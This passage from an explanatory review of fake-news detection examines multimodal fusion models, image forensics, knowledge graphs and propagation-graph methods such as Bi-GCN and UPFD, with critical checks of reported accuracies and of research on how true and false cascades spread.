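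h = [(1 − a)t; (1 − a)v; a·m]

where m is an embedding of the text and image combined. When the two distributions agree, a is near 0 and the separate embeddings dominate. When they differ, a is near 1 and the combined embedding dominates, because the relation between caption and picture is then more likely to matter. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, CAFE reached 84.0% on Weibo-17, 88.2% on Weibo21 and 86.7% on GossipCop. These figures compare whole models, so they don't isolate the effect of the weighting.

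### Sending posts to different experts

Liu and colleagues argue that CAFE's single weight hides different situations. Their detector, MIMoE-FND, is a mixture of experts, meaning that it contains several small networks and a gate that decides which of them handles a given input. The gate learns from two questions about each post:

1. **Do the text and the image suggest the same verdict?** One classifier predicts the label from the text alone and another from the image alone. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical predictions and at most 0.69, measures how much they disagree. If the text gives a 0.9 probability of fake and the image 0.8, the divergence is 0.01. If the image gives 0.2 instead, it is 0.28.
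2. **Do they show the same thing?** The cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the text and the image answers this.

Fixed thresholds turn each answer into yes or no, which produces four types of post. The gate learns to recognise the type and sends the post to one of four fusion networks, each of which can learn to combine the evidence differently. In one example from GossipCop, a false story about Kanye West and Kim Kardashian was given a 0.37 probability of being fake from its text and 0.24 from its image, but the chosen network returned 0.73.

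Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the gate's training:

| Version of MIMoE-FND | Weibo-17 | Weibo21 | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 92.8% | 95.6% | 89.5% |
| Gate trained on neither question | 91.6% | 92.2% | 88.7% |
| Gate trained on verdict agreement only | 81.5% | 86.5% | 82.4% |
| Gate trained on text-image match only | 81.5% | 86.2% | 82.3% |
| Both questions, no balancing of experts | 82.7% | 86.0% | 81.8% |

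In the second row, where the gate learned its own routing without the four types, the detector lost only 0.8 to 3.4 points. On Weibo-17 the loss was 1.2 points, or about 24 of 1,996 test posts. Oddly, training the gate on one question does far more harm than training it on neither, which suggests that the routing is unstable. GossipCop's test set is 81% real, and without balancing the detector's F1 for fake articles there was just 0.067, so it was labelling almost every article real.

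The small gains also call for caution because Liu and colleagues trained with a single random seed for 50 rounds and reported the best test accuracy from any round, which amounts to tuning on the test set. They used existing training and test splits for Weibo-17 and GossipCop, and a 90/10 split for Weibo21.

Miao and colleagues develop the same idea with five experts. Three process information found only in the text, only in the image or only in a combined embedding. A fourth processes information that the inputs share, and a fifth processes information that emerges only when the inputs are combined. Training gives the experts these roles by replacing one input with random noise and comparing the results. For example, the noise should barely change the fourth expert's output but should change the fifth's a lot. The detector takes a weighted sum of all five outputs instead of choosing one.

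With the same frozen encoders and data splits, the full model had macro F1 scores, averaged over ten runs, of 0.940 on Weibo, 0.952 on Weibo21 and 0.872 on GossipCop, compared with 0.908, 0.921 and 0.832 for plain concatenation. Elaborate fusion therefore added 3 to 4 points to what the pretrained encoders achieved with a simple classifier.

Miao and colleagues also separately scored the posts on which the text-only and image-only classifiers disagreed. In Weibo, macro F1 was 0.862 on these posts and 0.962 on the others. In GossipCop, it was 0.761 and 0.911, respectively. Fusion should help most on posts with conflicting evidence, but they remain the hardest to classify.

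### Three kinds of evidence in a picture

Most of these detectors use an image encoder trained to recognise the content of a picture. Content can help predict a label because fake and real news use different pictures. *Survey of Generative Methods for Social Media Analysis* reports that images of real events vary more than those attached to fake ones. *Studying Fake News Spreading, Polarisation Dynamics, and Manipulation by Bots* cites work that found differences in how often particular places, weather and seasons appear. These differences are between collections of images, so a rainy scene may be more common in one class without being evidence that a particular claim is false.

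The second kind of evidence is traces of editing, which an encoder trained on content tends not to capture. A noise filter removes the scene and leaves the fine grain. One simple version subtracts the average of a pixel's neighbours from the pixel, so a pixel with value 103 between neighbours of 100 and 101 leaves 2.5. Grain depends on the camera and later processing, so a shark pasted in from another photo may have different grain from the water around it.

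Frequency analysis looks for traces of repeated saving. JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mix of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern. Editing a photo and saving it again rounds the amounts a second time, which can leave regular gaps and peaks in a count of how often each value occurs. *Exploiting Multi-domain Visual Information for Fake News Detection* (2019) presents a detector with one network for frequencies and another for pixels, and shows fake news images that the frequency network caught and the pixel network missed.

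Both kinds of trace can also have innocent causes. Platforms shrink and recompress uploaded photos, which can erase the marks of editing and add new ones. A genuine photo that has passed through several accounts may look heavily processed. People also crop and brighten genuine news photos.

The third kind is text inside the picture. Someone can post a screenshot of an invented government notice captioned only "Is this real?", so that the whole claim is in the image. Optical character recognition can extract the text, which the detector can then add to the caption before encoding it. An image encoder is a poor substitute if it first shrinks the picture to 224 by 224 pixels, as those used by Miao and colleagues and many others do. In a screenshot 1,080 pixels wide, letters 30 pixels high would shrink to about 6 pixels. SAFE's captioning step doesn't solve the problem either, because it describes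 the scene and would be more likely to mention a sign than to transcribe it.

### A genuine photo with a false caption

A classifier cannot detect the error from editing traces or content when a genuine photo's caption is wrong only about the place and date, as in the bridge post. Researchers call such a photo an out-of-context image. A real example is the photo from Vietnam that people shared after the Nepal earthquake.

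A similarity score may miss such posts because it measures whether text and picture share a subject. If the bridge post has a SAFE similarity of 0.95, an honest post about a real collapse, with a photo taken at the scene, could have the same score, and similarity could not tell them apart. During training, SAFE's similarity loss would be 0.05 for the honest post and 3.00 for the false one, and the only way to lower the false post's loss is to push the embeddings of a bridge caption and a bridge photo further apart. If the training data contain many out-of-context images, this loss will tend to make the similarity score less accurate.

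The assumption also fails for some true posts. Liu and colleagues point out that true posts often carry pictures unrelated to their text, such as a stock photo or a portrait of someone the article mentions. The examples that Zhou and colleagues chose to illustrate their method fit the assumption much better, with the three fake articles scoring between 0.001 and 0.044 and the three true ones between 0.966 and 0.983.

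More flexible fusion doesn't supply the missing information. MIMoE-FND would probably send the bridge post to an expert for matching text and images, which still has only the caption and the photo. Miao and colleagues give an example of a post whose caption and picture support each other, which their detector correctly classifies as real. The detector would find the same agreement between caption and photo in the bridge post.

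Detectors flag some out-of-context images, but it can be hard to tell why. Wang and colleagues show a tweet with an ordinary-looking picture that EANN detected but an image-only classifier missed. They attribute this to a description that misrepresents the picture. The wording alone might have been enough, since EANN was trained on tweets with similar labels and has no information about where or when the photo was taken.

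A detector could check the photo's context directly by running a reverse image search for an earlier copy, or by using landmarks and shop signs to identify the country. The camera's record of time and place would also help, but platforms usually remove it from uploaded photos.

### Adding outside facts

Some detectors look up facts about the people and places a story mentions. *KITE* (Patel and Jha, 2026) extracts the names of people, organisations and locations from an article and retrieves their entries from Wikidata, a public database of structured facts. It arranges these facts as a graph, with edges between related items, and a graph neural network condenses the graph into a knowledge embedding of 256 numbers. The model projects the text, image and knowledge embeddings to a common size and passes them to an attention layer, where each can draw on the other two. A final layer gives the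 probability that the article is fake, and three smaller layers give confidence scores, one for each input.

This could expose an article that gives a politician the wrong office or puts a city in the wrong country. It is less useful for breaking news. For the bridge post, Wikidata might list the river the bridge crosses and the year it opened, but not whether it was standing that morning. The entry also wouldn't show that the photo is of a different bridge.

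KITE's reported accuracy was 88.5% on 1,690 GossipCop test articles and 86.8% on 65 PolitiFact test articles, where a single article changes the accuracy by 1.5 points. The GossipCop figures are inconsistent. Patel and Jha report a precision of 0.926 and a recall of 0.959 on data that are 55% real and 45% fake, which would imply an accuracy of about 94%. They also list the PolitiFact accuracy of KAN, an earlier knowledge-based model, as 92.0% in one table and 85.9% in another. If 92.0% is correct, KITE was less accurate than KAN.

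Patel and Jha did not test a version without Wikidata, so their results cannot show whether the facts helped. XLNet, a language model that uses only the text, is listed at 88.4% on GossipCop, 0.1 points below KITE.

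## How is the spread of a story turned into a prediction?

Researchers first build a propagation graph from the platform's records, which involves most of the guesswork. A neural network then uses the graph to estimate the probability that the story is fake.

### Working out who reposted from whom

Replies are easy to arrange as a tree because each one is linked to the post it answers. Reposts are harder because Twitter stores the original tweet as the source even when a user retweets someone else's retweet, as Saikia, Gundale and colleagues (2022) explain in *Modelling Social Context for Fake News Detection*. For the invented Harrow Lane post, the record would link accounts B to F directly to A in a star, whether they all found the post through A or through one another.

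Monti, Frasca and colleagues (2019), in *Fake News Detection on Social Media using Geometric Deep Learning*, inferred the missing links from timestamps and follow relations. The five edges in the bridge cascade come from their two rules.

Because Twitter strictly limited requests for follow lists, Han, Karunasekeran and Leckie (2020) did not use them in *Graph Neural Networks with Continual Learning for Fake News Detection*. They drew an edge from an earlier tweet to a later one if the earlier user mentioned the later user, or if the later tweet followed within a set time, which they varied from one hour to ten. Taken literally, the time rule would give the bridge cascade 15 edges instead of five, since all six posts fall within an hour. Saikia and colleagues use similar rules and link a tweet to the original when neither applies.

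The follow rule assumes that people repost what the accounts they follow have shared. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*, point out that at least half of X's "For You" feed now comes from accounts the user doesn't follow. They propose a method that gives every earlier poster a probability of being the source:

p = γ × (follower share) + (1 − γ) × (recency share)

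The follower share is the account's followers divided by the followers of all earlier posters. The recency share is larger for accounts that posted more recently, and a parameter α controls how quickly it falls with time. With γ = 0.5 and α = 2, which are among the settings they tested, the probability that account E got the bridge story from B is 0.56, compared with 0.20 for D, 0.15 for C and 0.09 for A. Under the rules of Monti and colleagues, B is the only source.

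DeVerna and colleagues rebuilt 28,062 Twitter cascades of true and false news 100 times at each of nine settings, and compared the results with trees based on who follows whom. For cascades of more than about 100 posts, the average overlap was below 0.2, where 1 means identical edges. Two trees of the same size with that overlap share fewer than a third of their edges. The choice of method also changed the overall statistics, with significant differences in 122 of 135 comparisons of depth, breadth and a measure of virality.

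Nobody can say which version of the graph is right, because there is no record of the true paths. Even a platform's click data would not settle every case, since a user may see B's repost and then press the share button on A's original. A detector can still learn from an inaccurate graph if its training and test graphs were built with the same rules, but anything it learns about depth or breadth then depends partly on those rules.

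A news article usually has many source tweets, each with its own cascade. Han and colleagues joined these cascades by adding a node for the article and setting all of that node's features to zero.

### One graph convolution by hand

The most common way to process such a graph is the graph convolution, a layer that computes

H′ = σ(D^(−1/2) (A + I) D^(−1/2) H W)

Each row of H holds one node's features. A is the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. Adding the identity matrix I links each node to itself, so it keeps some of its own information. D lists how many links each node has, including the one to itself. W is a matrix of learned weights, and σ here replaces negative numbers with zero.

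For a single node i, the layer takes the features of the node and its neighbours, divides those of each neighbour j by √(dᵢdⱼ), where d is a node's number of links, and adds up the results. It then multiplies the sum by W and applies σ. Without the division, a source post with 200 reposts would get far larger values than one with two.

This example uses the first four accounts of the bridge cascade, A to D, renumbered 1 to 4 to avoid confusion with the matrix names. The edges are 1–2, 1–3 and 2–4. Each account has two features: whether it has over 1,000 followers and whether it is less than a year old. In this example, accounts 1 and 3 are less than a year old. W produces two numbers, the sum of its two inputs and the second input minus the first.

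| Account | Features (popular, new) | Links | Weighted sum | After W and σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (source) | (0, 1) | 3 | (0.33, 0.74) | (1.07, 0.41) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 3 | (0.33, 0.33) | (0.67, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 2 | (0, 0.91) | (0.91, 0.91) |
| 4 | (0, 0) | 2 | (0.41, 0) | (0.41, 0) |

For account 1, the first weighted sum is 0/3 + 1/3 + 0/√6 = 0.33, and the second is 1/3 + 0/3 + 1/√6 = 0.74. Account 4 began with two zeros and now has 0.41 from its popular neighbour, account 2. A second layer would also bring it information from account 1.

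Pooling then combines the nodes' values into one list for the whole graph. Averaging the last column gives (0.76, 0.33). If the classification layer has weights 1 and 2 and a constant of −1, the score is 0.76 + 2 × 0.33 − 1 = 0.42, and the probability that the story is fake is 1/(1 + e^(−0.42)) = 0.60.

If the graph used the platform's own record, account 4 would link to account 1 instead of account 2, and the same calculation would give 0.62. The weights are invented, so the size of the change means little, but the example shows that a guess about one retweet can change the prediction.

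### Monti and colleagues' Twitter study

Monti and colleagues started with claims from the archives of fact-checking organisations such as Snopes and PolitiFact, leaving out those with mixed verdicts. They gathered web pages that the fact-checkers had cited, and annotators judged whether each page repeated the claim or denied it. They gave pages that repeated the claim the same label as the fact-checker's verdict, and pages that denied it the opposite label.

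The dataset has 1,129 URLs, about 83% of them true. Between May 2013 and January 2018, 202,375 Twitter users spread them in 158,951 cascades. The features fall into four groups:

- User profile: location, language, settings, account creation date, verified status and an embedding of the user's self-description.
- User activity: the number of posts, favourites and lists.
- Network and spreading: follow relations, follower counts, the inferred cascade, retweet times and devices, and the number of replies, quotes, favourites and retweets.
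- Content: embeddings of the tweet's words and hashtags.

The network has two graph layers, followed by pooling and two ordinary layers. The graph layers use graph attention, which weights neighbours much as cross-attention weights the patches of a photo. Each neighbour gets a learned weight instead of the fixed 1/√(dᵢdⱼ). Two tweets are linked if either author follows the other or if the story passed between them. The attention function also takes the type of link as an input, so following someone can count differently from retweeting them.

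Monti and colleagues tested the network in two ways. In the first, it classified a URL using all its cascades, an average of 141. Five random splits each had 677 URLs for training, 226 for validation and 226 for testing. In the second, it used only one cascade of at least six tweets, and all cascades from a URL were kept in the same training, validation or test set. The mean ROC AUC over the first 24 hours of spread was 92.7% per URL and 88.3% per cascade.

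Neither figure is an accuracy, although the paper's abstract calls the detection "highly accurate (92.7% ROC AUC)". A test set had about 38 false URLs and 188 true ones, so a program that called every URL true would have an accuracy of 83% but an AUC of 50%. There are 7,144 ways to pair a false URL with a true one, and an AUC of 92.7% means that the network ranked the false URL higher in roughly 6,620 of those pairs. A network with that AUC could, for example, catch 30 of the 38 false URLs while wrongly flagging 19 true ones. Its accuracy would then be 88%, five points higher than calling every URL true, and nearly four in ten of its flags would be wrong.

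The result for single cascades also covers only cascades with at least six tweets, which were 5,976 cascades, or under 4% of the total. The average cascade had 2.79 tweets. Monti and colleagues set the minimum at six because performance stopped improving beyond that size.

Monti and colleagues tested whether the network could classify a story before it had finished spreading. They cut the cascades off at every hour from 0 to 24 and trained a separate model for each cut-off. For whole URLs, AUC passed 90% after about two hours and levelled off after about 15. For single cascades, it levelled off after about seven hours, by which time 91% of the average cascade had appeared. The largest jump came between the first tweet alone and one hour of spread, which suggests that even a little propagation data helps.

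Their ageing test used a chronological split, with the earliest 80% of URLs for training and validation and the rest for testing. Performance on URLs declined slightly after 180 days. In a similar test on single cascades, it fell by 4% after 260 days. The results are encouraging, but each test window contained only 73 URLs on average. At the dataset's usual rate, about 12 of them would be false, so a few stories could create or hide a decline.

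### What the user profiles contribute

Monti and colleagues also removed feature groups one at a time. The two most important groups, user profiles and network/spreading, together gave an AUC of nearly 90%. For single cascades, removing the tweets' content raised performance by 4%, and they left it out of the cascade model. The 15 most widely shared URLs accounted for 20% of those cascades, and tweets linking to the same URL tend to use similar words, so the network had probably memorised the wording of a few stories.

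The profile features are strong predictors, which suggests that the neural network learns a good deal about who shares false stories, as well as how stories travel. Monti and colleagues gave each user a credibility score, the proportion of the user's shared stories that were true minus the proportion that were false. They used the scores only for plotting, but users with high and low scores formed two distinct communities in the follow network. The numbers that the trained neural network computed for each user formed similar clusters.

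The random splits may have made the task easier because they kept URLs apart but not users. The dataset has roughly 443,000 tweets, or 2.2 per user, so some people very likely shared both training and test stories. An account's creation date and self-description nearly identify it, so a network could learn that certain accounts share false stories and recognise them in the test set. Monti and colleagues did not test on users absent from training, which would show how much this matters.

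Information about users can be useful without a graph. *The Role of User Profile for Fake News Detection* (2019) presents features made by averaging the profiles of everyone who shared a story. For the bridge post, the average follower count is 2,466 regardless of who reposted from whom.

A classifier that relies on who shares a story could help when the same groups repeatedly share false stories. It could also flag an accurate report because it circulates among users who have often shared false ones, or miss a false story that fools usually careful people.

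### Reading a tree of replies

Before graph convolutions became common, researchers compared or processed reply trees directly. In the paper that introduced Twitter15 and Twitter16, Ma and colleagues used a tree kernel, a function that measures how similar two trees are. It first compares individual posts:

f = e^(−t) [αE + (1 − α)J]

Here t is the difference between the two posts' delays after their source tweets, E compares the users, and J is the share of words and word pairs the posts have in common. The factor e^(−t) reduces the similarity of posts from different stages of a rumour, because early doubt may mean something different from late doubt. As printed, E is the distance between the users' features, which would make unlike users count as similar, but the program presumably reversed it. The kernel matches each post with the most similar one in the other tree, then compares the branches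 below them. A standard classifier uses the resulting similarities to choose a label.

Comparing every new tree with all the training trees is slow, so *Rumor Detection on Twitter with Tree-structured Recursive Neural Networks* (Ma, Gao and Wong, 2018) uses networks that process one tree at a time. The upward version starts at the ends of the branches and works toward the source post. At each post, it combines the post's words with the sum of the embeddings of its direct replies. The source's final embedding represents the whole tree. The downward version starts at the source and passes information along each branch, then takes the largest value in each position across the embeddings at the branch ends.

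The idea behind these networks is that a reply's meaning depends on which post it answers. "Exactly!" supports a rumour if it answers the source tweet but counts against it if it answers a denial. Ma and colleagues removed retweets from the trees because retweets add no words, so these networks classify conversations made up of the source tweet and its replies.

However, reply trees often have little branching for a model to use. *Interpretable Rumor Detection in Microblogs by Attending to User Interactions* (2020) notes that the trees in the usual datasets are very shallow, with most comments replying directly to the source tweet.

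### Bi-GCN: downward and upward

*Rumor Detection on Social Media with Bi-Directional Graph Convolutional Networks* (Bian, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) introduced Bi-GCN, a detector that applies graph convolution in both directions. One pair of layers uses edges from parent to child, and the other pair uses the same edges reversed. In the four-account example, the first downward layer gives account 4 the features of account 2, and the second adds those of account 1. The first upward layer gives account 1 the features of accounts 2 and 3, and the second adds those of account 4.

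Bian and colleagues also reinforce the source post by attaching its numbers from the previous layer to every node, including distant replies, after each layer. The detector averages the nodes separately for each direction, joins the two averages and classifies the result. During training, it randomly drops 20% of the edges in each round to discourage memorisation.

Bi-GCN's node features are word counts for the 5,000 highest-scoring words, weighted so that words found in few posts count for more. The model is therefore partly a text classifier. Its released code uses the Twitter file prepared for the recursive networks, so its Twitter graphs are probably also conversations without retweets.

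Twitter15 and Twitter16 have four classes of nearly equal size, so always choosing one class would give an accuracy of about 25%. The published accuracies are:

| Detector | Twitter15 | Twitter16 | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only, no tree | 54.8% | 58.5% | Three-fold |
| Tree kernel, without user features | 69.7% | 70.2% | Three-fold |
| Tree kernel, with user features | 75.0% | 73.2% | Three-fold |
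| Recursive network, upward | 70.8% | 71.8% | Five-fold |
| Recursive network, downward | 72.3% | 73.7% | Five-fold |
| Bi-GCN | 88.6% | 88.0% | Random five-fold |

Bi-GCN reached 96.1% accuracy on Weibo-16, where the two classes are almost equal in size, using random five-fold testing. In this method, researchers randomly divide the data into five parts and test on each in turn after training on the other four. Random folds, like random splits, can put stories about the same event in both the training and test data.

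The recursive networks look better against the tree kernel in their own 2018 paper than in this table. In that paper, Ma and colleagues list the tree kernel at 66.7% and 66.2%, well below the best scores they had published for it a year earlier. They may have left out user features, which the recursive networks don't use. The data also seem to differ, since the 2018 paper gives 1,181 trees for Twitter16, which originally had 818.

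Bi-GCN's lead over earlier methods is much larger, but its ablation tests don't show that most of it comes from using both directions or reinforcing the source. Reinforcing the source improved every version, and using both directions beat using either one. But even the weakest version, which had neither, outscored the earlier methods by a wide margin. Using only downward or only upward layers was not always better than ignoring direction. Bian and colleagues did not test Bi-GCN without its word features, so the results don't show how well the tree works by itself.

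### UPFD: users' past posts

Unlike Bi-GCN, which describes each node by what someone wrote about the story, Dou and colleagues' detector, UPFD, describes each user by what they have posted about other things. Dou and colleagues reasoned that people tend to share news that fits their existing views, so their past tweets should help predict which stories they spread. They collected nearly 20 million tweets, encoded them with BERT, and averaged each user's encodings to produce the node features.

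Accuracy on the balanced graph versions of PolitiFact and GossipCop, averaged over five runs with 20% of the stories for training, was:

| Input and model | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| News text only, word2vec | 76.5% | 84.6% |
| News text only, BERT | 71.0% | 85.8% |
| Graph with profile features | 77.4% | 92.2% |
| Monti and colleagues' design, rerun | 83.2% | 96.4% |
| UPFD | 84.6% | 97.2% |

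Word2vec is an older method that gives each word a fixed embedding. Past tweets were clearly more useful than profile facts, adding 7 points on PolitiFact and 5 on GossipCop. The full model beats the design of Monti and colleagues by only 1.5 points on PolitiFact, or about three of some 220 test stories. In a separate ablation on PolitiFact, a simpler version without the news text reached 85.6%, slightly above the full model, and still scored 81.6% with every edge removed from the graph.

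The 97.2% result on GossipCop needs particularly careful interpretation because all of the dataset's real stories come from E! Online, and users' past tweets may reveal whether they belong to that site's audience. A network could use this to separate the two classes without learning much about which celebrity stories are true.

Dou and colleagues downloaded each user's most recent tweets after FakeNewsNet had been created, so many were probably written after the user had shared the story, perhaps even after a fact-checker had debunked it. A detector running while the story spread would not have had those later tweets. For suspended or deleted accounts, Dou and colleagues filled the nodes with random tweets from other users who had shared the same story, because removing the accounts would have broken the cascade.

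### Language and tampering

Monti and colleagues argue that propagation has two advantages over content. Spreading patterns should carry over between languages, and they should be hard to fake because no individual user controls how a story spreads. They present both as likely benefits in their introduction, but they tested neither and in their conclusion call them conjectures for future research.

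Their model also depends on language. The URL version uses the words of tweets. The cascade version drops these, but its profile features still include an embedding of each user's self-description. Bi-GCN depends on a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Bian and colleagues report results on Chinese and English datasets separately, so they did not test whether a model trained in one language works in the other.

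Han and colleagues came closer to a language-independent detector by leaving out all text. Their eight node features include follower count, account age, verified status and the time of the tweet. Using only the first 100 tweets or the first five hours of each story, whichever was smaller, their models reached 81.1% accuracy on PolitiFact and 84.4% on GossipCop, averaged over five random splits with 75% of the stories for training. Adding follow relations changed these figures by less than a point. In the full datasets, always answering "real" would score 59% and 76%. The experiment shows that a detector can work without text, but both datasets are in English, and models trained on one could perform poorly on the other.

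Han and colleagues also expected the absence of text to make manipulation harder, but did not test this with an attack. Someone with many accounts can shape part of a cascade, even though an individual may be unable to control it. Gong and colleagues note that people spreading false stories can use bots to promote their posts and delete comments that challenge them. They also describe work in which a small change of punctuation in the propagation graph flipped the predictions of existing models, which is possible because many of these graphs have text in their nodes. Zeng and Peng (2025) designed attacks on graph-based detectors in *Robustness Evaluation of Graph-based News Detection Using Network Structural Information* and concluded that the detectors remain highly vulnerable to manipulation within social networks.

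## Does the shape of the spread reveal whether a story is true?

Graph-based detectors such as Bi-GCN and UPFD assume that true and false stories spread differently. The best-known evidence comes from *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), which traced about 126,000 Twitter cascades from 2006 to 2017. In these cascades, about 3 million people spread stories that six fact-checking organisations had investigated.

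### How false news spread on Twitter

Vosoughi and colleagues compared four properties of the cascades. Size is the number of users involved, depth is the number of reposts between the source and the most distant user, and breadth is the largest number of users at any one depth. Structural virality is the average distance between all pairs of users. The invented Harrow Lane cascade has a size of 6, a depth of 3, a breadth of 2 and a structural virality of 2.07. If all five accounts had reposted directly from A, its structural virality would have been 1.67.

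False stories scored higher than true ones on all four measures of spread. True cascades rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false ones routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. No true cascade went deeper than 10 reposts, but a few false ones reached 19. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Popular accounts don't explain the difference, because the users who spread false stories had fewer followers. After adjusting for the original poster's followers, activity and account age, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that false stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted.

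Some of these figures describe only the very largest cascades, but a detector has to judge ordinary ones too. A second sample better shows how much true and false cascades overlap. It consists of 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had covered, which three students checked by hand. False stories again spread more, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, was only 0.139 for depth, 0.131 for size and 0.066 for structural virality. With equal numbers of true and false cascades, the best cut-off for depth would therefore classify (1 + 0.139) / 2, or 57%, of them correctly, and the best cut-off for structural virality would classify 53% correctly. Combining the measures might do better, but the measures themselves overlap a great deal.

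### Comparing cascades of equal size

A cascade that reaches many people has to be broad, deep or both, as Ugander points out in Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?* False cascades might therefore be deeper and broader just because they are larger. Juul and Ugander (2021) tested this on the same Twitter data in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* by comparing true and false cascades of identical sizes.

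Suppose there are five true and five false cascades. Those with 10 users all have a depth of 2, and those with 100 users all have a depth of 5. Matching pairs each true cascade with a false one of the same size and drops any that have no partner:

| Cascades | With 10 users | With 100 users | Average depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All true | 4 | 1 | 2.6 |
| All false | 2 | 3 | 3.8 |
| Matched true | 2 | 1 | 3.0 |
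| Matched false | 2 | 1 | 3.0 |

False stories look deeper before cascades are matched by size only because more of them are large. If false cascades with 100 users instead had a depth of 7, the averages after matching would be 3.0 and 3.7, and that gap would be a real difference in shape.

In the Twitter data, almost all of the structural differences between true and false news disappeared when Juul and Ugander compared cascades of the same size, though false cascades were still larger overall. The method can detect differences where they exist, since structural differences remained after the same matching was applied to cascades of videos, pictures, news and petitions.

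A simple epidemic model in Juul's slides *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?* shows how false news could be more infectious than true news without leaving a trace in the shape of the tree. At each step, someone who has the story either passes it on or stops spreading it. In a very large population where anyone can reach anyone, the next event is a new infection with probability R₀/(1 + R₀) and a stop with probability 1/(1 + R₀), where R₀ is the average number of people each person infects. A cascade of four people takes three infections and four stops, so the probability of every such cascade depends on R₀ through the same factor, R₀³/(1 + R₀)⁷. Changing R₀ therefore changes how often cascades of four occur, but not what share of them are chains or stars.

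The retweet tree therefore adds little to a detector that already uses the number of retweets. Counting retweets does not require guessing who got the story from whom, but the final count is not available while the story is still spreading.

Results from other datasets are less uniform. *A study on information disorders on social networks during the Chilean social outbreak and COVID-19 pandemic* (2023) compares reply trees on Twitter and finds a significant difference in size between true and false content, but the differences in depth and breadth fall just short of significance. On Weibo, *Anger makes fake news viral online* (2020) reports higher structural virality for fake news, with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of about 0.159. But its examples include a true story with 630 nodes and a fake one with 600 that both spread almost entirely through direct reposts of the source.

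### When true stories spread more widely

Even the finding that false stories spread more widely depends on how researchers collect the data. Meyers, Weiss and Spanakis (2020), in *Fake News Detection on Twitter Using Propagation Structures*, found the opposite at Maastricht University. They used 310 real and 347 fake stories from the PolitiFact part of FakeNewsNet. Each story's graph contained every tweet that matched keywords from its headline, together with the retweets. The averages were:

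| | Real stories | Fake stories |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets per story | 1,212 | 412 |
| Retweets per story | 1,797 | 373 |
| Retweets per tweet | 3.13 | 3.19 |
| Days from first to last post | 1,338 | 321 |
| Followers per user | 34,607 | 8,835 |

The studies disagree partly because Meyers and colleagues measured whole stories, while Vosoughi and colleagues measured single cascades. Suppose 1,000 people tweet a true story separately and each gets one retweet, while 10 people tweet a false story and each gets 100. The true story has 2,000 posts and the false one 1,010, but the false story's cascades are about 50 times as large. The real data show signs of this pattern. In the 2018 study, a larger share of true rumours than false ones had more than 1,000 cascades, and in the Maastricht data, real and fake stories have nearly the same number of retweets per tweet.

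The keyword search also returned unrelated posts. One query, "One in Four – Congressman Joe Pitts", was meant to find an article about addiction but returned 24,338 tweets, including one about students sleeping four to a dormitory room. That query alone raises its class average by at least 70 tweets. A few such outliers may explain why the averages differ so much even though, as Meyers and colleagues note, the medians are very similar.

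Broad queries distort a story's lifetime too. A search for "Sid Miller", meant to find a fake image from 2016, picked up a tweet from 2011. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors* reports that single cascades last 150 hours on average for false rumours and 72 hours for true ones, the reverse of the Maastricht result.

The results also depend on which stories are studied. *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2022) examined 15,256 tweets that volunteers had reviewed in Twitter's Birdwatch pilot, the forerunner of Community Notes. Tweets marked misleading received an estimated 36.62% fewer retweets than those marked not misleading, after adjusting for the author's influence. The notes probably didn't slow the tweets, since few users could see them at the time. Volunteers tended to review posts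 from influential accounts, while professional fact-checkers tend to choose rumours from less influential ones. The volunteers also marked only 872 tweets as not misleading, and people may defend a tweet mainly when it is already popular.

In *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) found that misinformation spread more slowly than other political content around the 2020 US election. It relied on long chains of sharing among a small group of users, whereas other content spread mainly from Pages, which broadcast to many followers at once. This difference in shape partly reflects who shared the content and which Facebook features they used. Aggressive moderation before the election also contributed to the slower spread. A detector that learned from Twitter cascades to treat fast spread as a sign of falsehood could therefore make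 systematic mistakes on Facebook.

### What the Maastricht classifiers learned

Meyers and colleagues also trained two classifiers without using the wording of the stories or tweets. The first was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It reached 85% accuracy with all 11 features and 87% with the best eight, while always guessing the most common label would score 53%. The 87% is somewhat inflated because they chose those eight features by comparing the scores of every possible combination.

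Two features alone, the story's lifetime and the average number of followers, gave 81.44%, and neither describes the shape of a graph. Lifetime may partly measure how generic the headline's keywords are, since Meyers and colleagues suggest that the keywords of real stories are more likely to recur in later years. Lifetime is also of little use for early detection, because nobody knows it until the story has stopped spreading.

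The second classifier, a graph neural network, reached 73.3% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 7.5 points across ten test folds. Meyers and colleagues linked every retweet directly to the original tweet, as Twitter's records do, so no graph was deeper than one step and the network had almost no shape to learn from. It was given the delay between each tweet and its retweets but not the time between separate tweets, so it could not directly work out a story's lifetime, the random forest's most useful feature. Comparing the two accuracies therefore provides little evidence about whether graph networks are better or worse than simpler classifiers.

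### Removing or scrambling the edges

In a December 2025 paper, Karn and Jensen tested more directly whether edges matter. They compared five graph networks with a multilayer perceptron that ignores edges. The perceptron averages the features of all the nodes in a graph and passes the result through two ordinary layers. They used the balanced graph versions of GossipCop and PolitiFact, where guessing gives about 50% accuracy.

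Among the graph networks, GCN uses the graph convolution calculated by hand for the bridge cascade, GAT uses graph attention, and GraphSAGE averages the features of neighbouring nodes. GNNCL is the design of Han and colleagues, and GCNFN is that of Monti and colleagues. All received the same 768 numbers per node. Accuracy over ten folds, with 95% confidence intervals, was:

| Model | GossipCop | PolitiFact |
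|---|---|---|
| GCN | 91.2% ± 1.7 | 70.5% ± 10.7 |
| GAT | 91.5% ± 3.9 | 82.1% ± 4.3 |
| GraphSAGE | 91.7% ± 1.8 | 76.3% ± 8.6 |
| GNNCL | 91.2% ± 6.3 | 80.7% ± 7.8 |
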